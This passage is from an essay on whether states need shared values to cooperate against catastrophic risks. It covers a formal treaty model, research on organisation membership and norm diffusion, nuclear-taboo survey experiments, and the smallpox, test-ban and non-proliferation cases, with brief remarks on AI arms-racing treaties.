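Suppose the states' ideal points are *d* apart and each state moves a distance *x* towards the other. Each loses *x*² by moving, and the remaining gap between their policies is *d* − 2*x*. Moving slightly further increases a state's loss by 2*x* per unit. A state acting alone narrows the gap by one unit for each unit it moves, which is worth *w* to it, so it stops when *x* reaches *w*/2. Together, the two states close a distance of *w* without a treaty, so they reach the same policy if *d* is at most *w*.

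A treaty lets the two states move together. When both move one unit, the gap narrows by two, which is worth 2*w* to each state, so both do best to continue until *x* reaches *w*. Together they can now close a gap of up to 2*w*. If *d* is between *w* and 2*w*, the best treaty harmonises their policies fully. If *d* is greater than 2*w*, the best treaty only narrows the gap to *d* − 2*w*. Each state's payoff is then −*w*² − *w*(*d* − 2*w*) with the treaty and −*w*²/4 − *w*(*d* − *w*) without it, so each gains *w*²/4 from the treaty.

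The next table shows the results for *w* = 1. Gains are for each state, compared with having no treaty.

| Distance *d* | Gap with no treaty | Gap under the best treaty | Gain from the best treaty | Gain from full harmonisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

States that are 4 apart would each lose 0.75 by adopting identical rules, but gain 0.25 from a treaty that brings their rules only halfway together. If their negotiators insist on a common standard, they will fail to reach an agreement and may wrongly conclude that their governments are too different to cooperate.

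The farther apart states are, the smaller the share of the distance between them that the best treaty closes. States that are 4 apart close half of it, and states that are 10 apart close only a fifth. But once states are more than 2*w* apart, what each concedes and what each gains no longer change with distance, so distance alone never removes the case for some agreement.

Distance between states' values can make agreement fail when combined with the cost of verification. Each state still gains by cheating. At a distance of 4, it gets −3 if both comply and −2.75 if it alone acts as it would have without a treaty. The parties therefore need to check on each other. If checking costs each of them a fixed 0.3, no treaty is worthwhile at any distance when *w* is 1, because the gain is never more than 0.25. Distance matters if partial limits cost more to check than a common rule, as they often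 do. Inspectors can more easily establish that a laboratory has none of a forbidden virus than that it has less than a permitted amount. Suppose a common rule costs each state 0.1 to check and a partial limit costs 0.3. States 2 apart then gain 0.15 from a common rule, while states 4 apart lose 0.05 by signing the partial treaty that would otherwise suit them best.

The result depends on how far apart states' values are relative to *w*. If *w* doubles from 1 to 2, states that are 4 apart can harmonise fully, and each gains 1 instead of 0.25, which is enough to make agreement worthwhile with either kind of checking. This supports the view that common interests can be enough, because a danger that makes each state care more about the other's conduct can compensate for a large difference in values. But *w* will be high only if governments believe in the danger.

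States can expect no more than the best treaty can achieve. Bowen, Broz and Schneider apply a formal model of international organisations to trade policy and show that such organisations can never fully correct the harm countries' policies do to one another if states put their sovereignty first.

### Do similar states cooperate more?

To test these ideas, many researchers measure how similar states are by their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. States that regularly vote alike receive ideal points close together. Other researchers compare states' alliances or political systems. Most of the studies below measure cooperation by which states belong to the same organisations.

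Voeten himself finds that ideology affects which international organisations states join. In *Ideological Structure and Membership in International Institutions*, another chapter of his book, he shows that communist states mostly stayed out of the core organisations of the liberal order during the Cold War. States of every ideological position have joined organisations since then, but like-minded states still tend to join the same ones.

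In a draft of *The Forces of Attraction* (2019), the political scientists Christina Davis and Tyler Pratt compared this kind of similarity with economic interest. They studied 157 states and 252 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014, and recorded whether each state belonged to each organisation in each year, which produced about 1.18 million observations. They measured alignment mainly by the share of an organisation's members with which a state had a formal alliance, and economic interest by the state's trade with the members.

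Alignment had a modest effect on average. When the share of allies among the members increased by one standard deviation, or 22 percentage points, the predicted chance of membership rose from 23 to 26 per cent. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy raised that chance by more than 7 percentage points.

Davis and Pratt then fitted two models together, one predicting membership from alliances and the other from trade, and estimated which explained each observation better. The alliance model did better for 48.4 per cent of observations and the trade model for the rest. When they measured only ties to the largest economy, the alliance model's share was 59.9 per cent. Its share was 55 per cent for observations of non-democracies and 38 per cent for observations of democracies. A later version of the study, a chapter in Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), puts the alliance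 model's overall share at 44 per cent.

The finding that alignment explains about half of membership decisions needs some caution. The method divided every observation between alliances and trade, so it could not attribute anything to shared values or other causes. Most observations also do not record a decision, because they include every year in which a state remained a member or stayed outside, and governments rarely reconsider their membership. However, Davis and Pratt also looked at states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a year, as Cuba did after its 1959 revolution. Over the next five years, these states were clearly more likely to leave organisations populated by their former allies, but the evidence that they joined organisations with their new allies was weaker.

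A state's political system also affects which organisations it joins. *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, a conference paper by Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), examined which states joined regional organisations between 1925 and 2010. It followed each pair of state and organisation over time and controlled for alliances, trade and region. A change from autocracy to democracy raised a state's yearly chance of joining an all-democratic organisation by 0.8 percentage points. A change from democracy to autocracy raised its yearly chance of joining an all-autocratic one by 0.3 points.

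These effects are small in absolute terms, but the share of allies among an organisation's members would have to rise by 73 points to match the first. The sorting was stronger during the Cold War, when the corresponding figures were 1.9 and 0.9 points. Tallberg and Vikberg found no sign that states left organisations because the other members had different political systems. Dissimilar governments may therefore find it harder to join an arrangement together than to stay in one, although states may also avoid joining organisations they would later want to leave.

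Membership is an imperfect measure of cooperation, since a state can join an organisation and do little. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds, 1999) uses a more direct measure, drawn from COPDAB, a database of friendly and hostile events between states. Leeds developed a game-theoretic model in which two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy, and she found support for this in the data.

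Her explanation does not require the two governments to share any values. Leaders differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can withstand a failed policy and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. As Tallberg and Vikberg describe the argument, autocrats face fewer constraints at home and can adjust more easily, so they are willing to make agreements with each other that democracies would avoid. They also cite Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) for a narrower version, in which autocracies of the same type, such as two single-party states, recognise each other's particular constraints and are especially likely to cooperate.

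Patterns from the twentieth century may not hold today. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) used data from 1816 to 2023 to study a related question, whether democracies belong to more organisations than autocracies do. They do over the whole period, but the relationship holds mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, when democracy was spreading, and generally not since 2000. A finding based on the decades after 1945 may therefore depend a good deal on the politics of those decades.

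### Shared values or shared security interests?

Alignment could affect cooperation without any common values. Davis and Pratt give two reasons. Trade makes a partner richer, and a richer partner can afford a stronger army, so states prefer to enrich their allies. Powerful states can also exchange membership in economic organisations for support on security. To strengthen its alliance with Japan, the United States encouraged other GATT members to admit the country without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers. Western governments accepted Turkey into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1961 because it was a NATO ally, although it could contribute little to economic coordination.

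The differences between issues also support this explanation. Alignment affected membership in security organisations about twice as much as in economic ones, and its effect was smallest in environmental organisations. Davis and Pratt expected this because environmental organisations restrict harmful policies for everybody's benefit and so have few favours to give allies. If general agreement on values were the main cause, the effect should not depend so much on what an organisation can offer.

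UN votes do not establish whether two governments share values. Davis and Pratt obtained similar results when they replaced alliances with similarity in voting, and their published article (2020) refers more broadly to "foreign policy similarity". But a government may vote with another because the two agree or because it depends on the other's aid or protection, and the ideal point estimated from its votes is the same in either case.

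Tallberg and Vikberg provide better evidence that something other than security is involved, since political systems still mattered when they controlled for alliances. But they offer three explanations and do not test them against each other. Governments of the same type may understand each other's constraints, as in Leeds's argument. They may want help protecting their form of rule, which is an interest. The third explanation, that they identify with each other because they hold the same principles, is the only one about shared values.

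Controlling for alliances may also hide part of the effect of values. If two governments form an alliance because they share an outlook, and the alliance then leads them to join the same trade organisation, the effect of their outlook will appear in a statistical model as an effect of the alliance. The effect of values can also be overestimated when neighbours on the same side of a conflict come to have similar political systems. Even a common ideology does not always prevent conflict. The Soviet Union and China were both communist one-party states, but their troops fought each other on the border in 1969.

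States may also cooperate because of the ties they have already built. *Network Ties, Social Capital, and Multilateral Cooperation* (Davis and Liu 2026), a preliminary paper, compares groups of states with similar levels of shared preferences from 1961 to 2014. Groups with dense networks of alliances and common memberships voted together more often on controversial UN resolutions, while networks of trade agreements had no such effect. Davis and Liu attribute this to trust and argue that neither shared interests nor shared ideology is enough for collective action. However, voting together is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a weapon.

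These measures are broad, which seriously limits their use for catastrophic risks. An ideal point based on all UN votes summarises a state's position on many subjects, from colonialism to human rights, so it is a poor guide to whether the state shares a norm on one particular danger. General differences may also matter less when an organisation has a single task. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members was related to an organisation's design only in general-purpose organisations, where the two kinds of government differ more in what they want. A treaty on one class of weapon or technology is more like a single-task organisation.

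These studies also mostly cover situations in which governments could choose their partners. An economic organisation can usually function without any particular state, so its members can admit friends and exclude rivals. A treaty to restrain dangerous AI would have to include every state able to build such systems. These states probably have a high *w* towards one another if they believe in the danger. If so, evidence from cases where governments chose their partners may make cooperation between these states look harder than it is.

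## Can norms change what states want?

Voeten's model takes each state's ideal point as given and works out which agreements are possible. Keohane's theory also begins with interests that governments already have. Scholars who take this approach, often called rationalists, see norms as a way for states to get what they already want. Constructivists, whose approach became influential in the 1980s and 1990s, argue that shared ideas also shape what states want. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The difference lies in how Americans understand their relationship with each country. A rationalist could answer that Americans have simply learned what Britain is likely to do.

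The disagreement matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where shared expectations do not remove the temptation to race while the other side holds back. Officials who came to regard racing as wrong might no longer be tempted. Their rival would still need to know that their attitude had changed, and governments cannot easily prove this to each other.

### Two reasons to follow a norm

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguish two ways of deciding what to do. Under a logic of consequences, people compare the likely results of their options and choose the best. Under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their position ought to do. An officer whose troops have captured an enemy field hospital might protect the doctors because the enemy holds some of his own side's doctors and could retaliate. Or he might protect them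 because soldiers should not harm medical staff, without considering retaliation.

Both officers behave the same way, so we can't tell from their behaviour alone which logic they followed. We can learn more by changing the consequences. If the enemy no longer held any prisoners, the first officer would have less reason to protect the doctors, while the second would have as much reason as before. Jervis relied on this kind of test in his judgement about the bombing sanctuaries in Korea.

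People can also follow both logics at once. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) argues that opposing norms to rational choice is unhelpful, because campaigners often calculate carefully how to change what other people value. The British suffragettes acted inappropriately by the standards of their time, breaking windows and refusing to pay taxes, in order to change those standards.

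### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages, each with a different mechanism. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that a kind of conduct is right or wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning.

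Persuasion often depends on how campaigners describe an issue. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that name, because many people think well of male circumcision. They gained more support once they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Campaigners also need an organisation to work from, either one they set up or an existing body such as the United Nations. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very difficult to explain many norm entrepreneurs' motives without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the cause.

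The second stage begins at a tipping point, when enough states have adopted the norm for others to follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states, about a third of the total, had given women the vote by 1930, more than 80 years after the Seneca Falls convention launched the American campaign. Some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The estimate summarises past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had yet explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

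It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may have contributed to its rapid spread afterward. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

The number of states that accept a norm is a poor guide to how well it reduces catastrophic risk, because a few critical states can defeat its purpose by rejecting it. More than 70 states, over a third of the world's total, have joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has.

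After the tipping point, a norm spreads rapidly as states press each other to adopt it through praise and criticism, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade and give three reasons why governments yield. Governments want to look legitimate, partly because their citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of and to think well of themselves. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some did afterwards.

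In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate whether to follow it. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful, for example. Habit and professional training both contribute to internalisation. Training teaches doctors and soldiers what to value as well as how to do their jobs.

Rationalists can accept much of this account. A government that signs a treaty to avoid criticism may want exactly what it wanted before and just have a new reason to sign. The constructivist claim depends on the persuasion in the first stage and the internalisation in the third, and internalisation is hard to observe because people seldom talk about options they no longer consider. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that governments have changed what they want.

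Many norms never reach a tipping point. The international temperance campaign failed, although the temperance movement had many of the same organisers as the campaign for women's suffrage. Margaret Keck and Sikkink suggest that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if only a few steps connect the act to the injury. Germ weapons fit this description well, but training a dangerous AI system fits it less well because the harm is uncertain and many steps removed. Finnemore and Sikkink also report that Richard Price objects to explanations of this kind. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than several others that remained legal, and that the older ban on poison helped to sustain the prohibition on chemical weapons.

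### How much culture must states share?

A cascade can happen only if governments care what other governments think of them. Hedley Bull, a member of the English School of international relations, offered an explanation of why they might. He distinguished between a system and a society of states, as Yoshimatsu (1998) describes in *International Regimes, International Society, and Theoretical Relations*. States form a system when they affect one another's decisions. They form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, consider themselves bound by common rules, and maintain common institutions such as diplomacy and international law.

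Bull's society of states doesn't require much agreement. It begins when states calculate that each will keep its independence more securely if all accept some limits. The basic rules are to respect sovereignty, keep agreements and limit violence.

Martin Wight, another member of the English School, held that a system of states also needed some cultural unity among its members to come into being. European history seemed to support him, because the first rules of the modern system developed among Christian states. In the school's account, the Ottoman Empire, Japan and China joined later by accepting European values, and the new states of Asia and Africa followed after decolonisation. Bull himself saw the weaker common culture of this larger society as a problem for its future. If Wight was right, governments with different cultures would have a poor foundation for any agreement on catastrophic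 risks.

Christian Reus-Smit challenges this history in *On Cultural Diversity* (2018). He argues that international orders have usually developed among culturally diverse peoples, and that their rulers had to decide which differences to recognise and how to organise them. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 gave legal standing to Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists in the Holy Roman Empire after 30 years of war. The Ottoman Empire gave its Christian and Jewish communities separate legal standing under Muslim rule. On this view, working rules for managing difference can sustain order without a common culture.

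These examples do not settle the matter, because Wight could reply that the parties at Westphalia were all Christian and that the Ottoman arrangements governed subjects of one empire, not relations between independent states. However, Reus-Smit needs to show only that order can arise without cultural unity, and relations between European and Ottoman rulers support that claim. In the 1530s, for example, France allied with the Ottoman sultan against the Catholic Habsburgs. Shared rules of diplomacy may therefore be enough for states to start negotiating, though they still have to agree on what the danger is.

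### Experts as carriers of beliefs

Experts can help governments reach that agreement. The political scientist Peter Haas uses the term epistemic community for a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite his study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with other ecologists.

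Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, developed a new theory of arms control. They argued that the superpowers, though enemies, had a common interest in avoiding a war neither wanted. Each would be safest if both could still retaliate after being attacked, because then neither would gain by striking first. Missile defences were therefore dangerous, because a state that expected its rival to build them would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to overcome them.

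Members of the group took these ideas into the Kennedy administration. They and their colleagues also discussed the ideas with Soviet scientists, at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs and in smaller meetings. Many Soviet officials at first thought it absurd to restrict a weapon that only protected people. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, argued this in June 1967, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed him to accept limits. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

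In Adler's account, the American theory gave the two governments a common understanding of the problem, without which they might not have seen anything to negotiate about. In Krasner's terms, they came to share a principle. The Soviet leaders already wanted to survive a nuclear age, and the theory changed their view of how to do it without requiring them to adopt American values.

The Soviet leaders also had more ordinary reasons to sign. Their defences around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack, and by 1970 the United States was building a more advanced system. Limiting a rival's better technology makes sense under almost any theory of deterrence. The timing fits both explanations, so the case is stronger evidence that expert contacts can prepare an agreement than that they caused this one. Chinese and Western scientists have held similar dialogues on AI since 2023.

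### The case for a nuclear taboo

Constructivists make their strongest claim about a catastrophic risk in the case of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945. Deterrence is an obvious explanation for restraint between nuclear powers, but Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that it cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, as in Vietnam or the 1991 war with Iraq. In her view, a taboo developed, meaning a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it.

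Some of Tannenwald's most striking evidence comes from officials who disliked the norm. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They saw it as an obstacle because other people believed that using such weapons was wrong, though they did not believe this themselves. At that point, the norm affected the two men through the consequences of breaking it. She argues that many later officials came to share the belief.

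In most of her cases, American leaders also had other reasons for restraint. They worried that the Soviet Union would respond, that they would set a precedent, or that the available targets did not suit nuclear weapons. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers to call the restraint a tradition, which depends partly on states' concern for their reputations and is easier to abandon than a taboo.

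American support for the atomic bombing of Japan has fallen since 1945. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares a poll from that year with a 2015 repeat. In 1945, 53.5 per cent of Americans supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 per cent wished the United States had quickly dropped many more. By 2015, these figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 per cent. But attitudes to one past event may not predict what people would support in a new war.

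### Would the public break it?

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the nuclear taboo by varying how likely a conventional strike was to succeed. A national sample of Americans read a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Most opponents of nuclear use seemed to object mainly because it would set a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Because that objection is about consequences, it would not count as a taboo in Tannenwald's sense.

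A second experiment, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017), used a scenario with more deaths. In July 2015, the polling company YouGov questioned a representative sample of Americans (620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*). The scenario was a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran had attacked the United States, and in the version that The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* describes, 10,000 American soldiers had already died in the resulting war. The United States could advance on Tehran, which would kill another 20,000, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another.

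About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the strike when it killed 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it when it killed 2 million. Asked whether they would approve if the president had ordered the strike, about 60 per cent said yes in both versions. Approval is an easier test than preference, because many people support their president once a decision has been made, but a twentyfold increase in civilian deaths still made almost no difference to it. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from the Stanford centre where Sagan works, adds that higher death tolls seemed to make people more inclined to justify the deaths as retribution or to blame the victims. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

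Two other results suggest some aversion to nuclear strikes. Sixty-seven per cent of people supported a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians, 11 points more than the share who preferred the equivalent nuclear strike. When a diplomatic settlement was also an option, 41.1 per cent chose it and 40.3 per cent chose the nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extended the Iran experiment to 2,957 American adults, surveyed online in September and October 2024. The researchers varied how many soldiers a nuclear strike would save, from nearly none to 40,000. The table compares these results with those of 2015.

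| Survey and question | American soldiers saved | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | Strike kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, prefer the strike | 20,000 | 56% | 48% |
| 2015, approve of the strike | 20,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 2024, prefer the strike | No number given | 14% | 15% |
| 2024, prefer the strike | 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Support was lower in 2024, even when the strike would save twice as many soldiers. This doesn't establish that the norm became stronger, because the later participants were paid volunteers from a survey website, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But within the 2024 survey, the researchers randomly assigned people to versions, so the effect of military deaths is clear. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save only 100 soldiers, and the share rose with the number of soldiers it would save.

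The options people had seen earlier also affected their choices. Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time among continuing the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 people and a strike that would kill 2 million. Among people who had first considered only the smaller strike, 32.2 per cent now chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40 per cent of those who had first considered only the larger one. Some respondents described the smaller strike as a bargain compared with the larger one. If people regarded nuclear use as unthinkable, such a comparison should have had little influence on them.

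These results are evidence against a taboo among the American public, but they are consistent with a weaker norm. About 70 per cent of the choices in the 2024 survey were for continuing the ground war, and many people explained their choice by saying that killing civilians was wrong or that nuclear weapons were evil. A large minority seem to accept the norm unless breaking it would save enough American lives. Such a norm can sustain an agreement when the temptation to break it is moderate, but it is least reliable in a desperate war, when restraint matters most.

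Critics question whether the scenarios measure what people would really support. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out real political stakes and context. The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the answers. UMass Amherst reported that in a survey by its Human Security Lab, 83 per cent of Americans thought another nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legal. The lab's director wrote in an article reprinted by Iran Daily that support for a strike on an Iranian city fell sharply when her team changed the question slightly, especially when the new wording prompted people to think about ethics or law. In a real crisis, some officials and commentators would raise ethical and legal objections, but others would argue for the strike.

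A more basic objection is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the early experiments, pointed to a divide between the public and political leaders. Almost nobody in Washington, in either party, was seriously proposing to use nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, although some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option 50 years earlier. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, accepts that the surveys provide impressive, if contested, evidence about public attitudes, but finds the theory behind them problematic. A norm between states consists of what governments expect of one another and can justify to one another, which surveys of individual citizens do not measure.

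Some evidence suggests that officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises, and found that the players were generally unwilling to use these weapons. The players knew that nobody would die, so this evidence has the same weakness as the surveys. If restraint depends on officials, it depends on a small number of people, and the surveys suggest that the public might not stop a president who wanted to break the norm.

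Colin Powell, the senior American military officer during the 1991 war with Iraq, recalls in his memoir *My American Journey* that the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked him about nuclear options. Powell answered that they were not going to let that genie loose, but he still had a small team study the options. The team concluded that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which confirmed Powell's doubts about their practical value. Nobody can know whether he would have kept to his first answer if the team had found that one weapon would be enough.

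## Have rivals cooperated on catastrophic risks without shared values?

Powell's convictions and his practical doubts both gave him reason not to use nuclear weapons in 1991, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Cooperation between declared enemies is a better test of whether shared values are necessary. If two governments reject each other's values and still act together against a common danger, something other than shared values must explain it.

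### The case for interests

In *Does international cooperation require shared values?* (2018), Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, argued that it does not. European leaders were still appealing to shared values after a divided G7 summit, but she thought relying on such values was folly. She considered China, Russia and the Trump administration unlikely to adopt Europe's outlook, just as joining the World Trade Organization had not made China a liberal democracy. She argued that governments should instead work out their own long-term strategic interests, find where these overlap with other countries' interests, and set up ways to accommodate one another.

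A common long-term interest achieves little if governments act on short-term ones, as one of Woods's examples illustrates. She cites a forecast that American tariffs on steel and aluminium would eliminate 16 jobs for every job they saved, but she accepts that the tariffs were popular with some of the president's supporters.

Others apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risks. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* sets aside arguments about values because it holds that nuclear cooperation succeeds only when each state finds it in its own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a race would endanger even the winner,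 and they also doubt that winning would bring the dominance that supporters of racing expect. A government could accept this argument without sharing its rivals' moral outlook.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, also start from interests but expect less cooperation. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that no great power can be sure of another's intentions, so each tries to become as strong as possible relative to its rivals. Great powers may still cooperate, but only while an agreement does not put them at a disadvantage. A realist would not be surprised that the United States left the 1972 missile-defence treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed.

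### Smallpox

Governments agreed that smallpox was an evil long before they cooperated much against it. According to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, the first assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted in 1948 to make the disease a priority. In 1953 the WHO's head proposed eradicating it worldwide. The Science History Institute's *Political Ills* recounts that the United States thought this too expensive and complicated, while the Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO and said nothing.

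In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, called for the worldwide eradication of smallpox and promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year (Manela 2010, *A Pox on Your Narrative*). The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year across its long southern borders. The campaign would also advertise Soviet medicine and challenge the WHO's malaria programme, which was largely funded by the United States and gave the Soviets no role. The American delegation showed little interest. For several years the smallpox programme had a staff of five and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

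American policy on smallpox eradication changed in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation in poorer countries, and President Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show his commitment to international cooperation. The United States also had a financial reason to support eradication. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the country was spending $15–20 million a year to keep smallpox out. Its eventual contribution of $32 million to the eradication campaign equaled about two years of that spending.

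Rivalry was one reason the American and Soviet governments worked together to eradicate smallpox. An American official defended foreign health aid to a domestic audience by arguing that disease and poverty were the best breeding ground for communism. Reinhardt's *The End of a Global Pox* treats the eradication campaign as an exercise of American power.

The people who ran it did share some norms. Manela finds that American and Soviet experts both believed in using modern science to develop poorer countries, though they disagreed about how those countries should organise their societies. Both also inherited a belief, well established by the 1930s, that work against epidemics should continue despite governments' other disputes. They also accepted the same technical standards. Five countries, including both superpowers, wrote a manual on making and testing the vaccine.

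Compliance mostly meant supplying vaccine that worked. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Donald Henderson, the American who led the WHO's smallpox programme, resolved the matter privately with Soviet officials. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta divided the advanced analysis of field samples between them. Outbreaks were hard to hide for long because almost everybody who caught the disease developed a visible rash.

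The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. The Soviet Union had supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion vaccine doses, and the United States had provided much of the money. Henderson later recalled only one political quarrel, when the final report's Soviet co-author refused to include a line by the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn that the staff had taken as a motto. Manela finds from the archives that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson remembered, but he has no doubt that the campaign needed both superpowers.

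Working together on disease did little to improve the rest of the US-Soviet relationship. *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* (Jones 2021), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, describes an earlier project on polio. The American virologist Albert Sabin had a new vaccine but too few Americans to test it on, because so many had already received an older one. From 1956 he worked with Soviet scientists, who tested it on millions of people. The Cuban Missile Crisis happened a few years later, between the polio project and the smallpox campaign.

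### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

Unlike eradicating smallpox, limiting nuclear weapons threatened both superpowers' military strength. Yet in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Fear of fallout was one motive for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. An American test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. President Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. In July 1963 he told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

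The treaty left out underground tests because the three governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. They had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three. The negotiators therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

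The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected people from fallout more than it slowed the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

According to Jones, the superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because neither wanted anyone except its closest allies to have nuclear weapons. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) describes how even those allies complicated the talks, whose outcome depended on NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons. One plan was for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several member countries, which the Soviet government feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. The Americans dropped that plan, and the Soviets tolerated American nuclear weapons in Europe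 as long as they stayed under American control.

The superpowers shared a norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it mainly restricted other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what *The Nuclear Club* calls the official nuclear club to five members. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and never joined.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) compare the superpowers to a cartel. To achieve widespread restraint, the superpowers must jointly coerce some states, since a state under pressure from only one could turn to the other. Because coercion takes considerable resources, they can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily in return for the benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Coe and Vaynman document this collusion in the treaty negotiations, where each superpower pressed its own clients to sign. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted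 when states failed to join or comply, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

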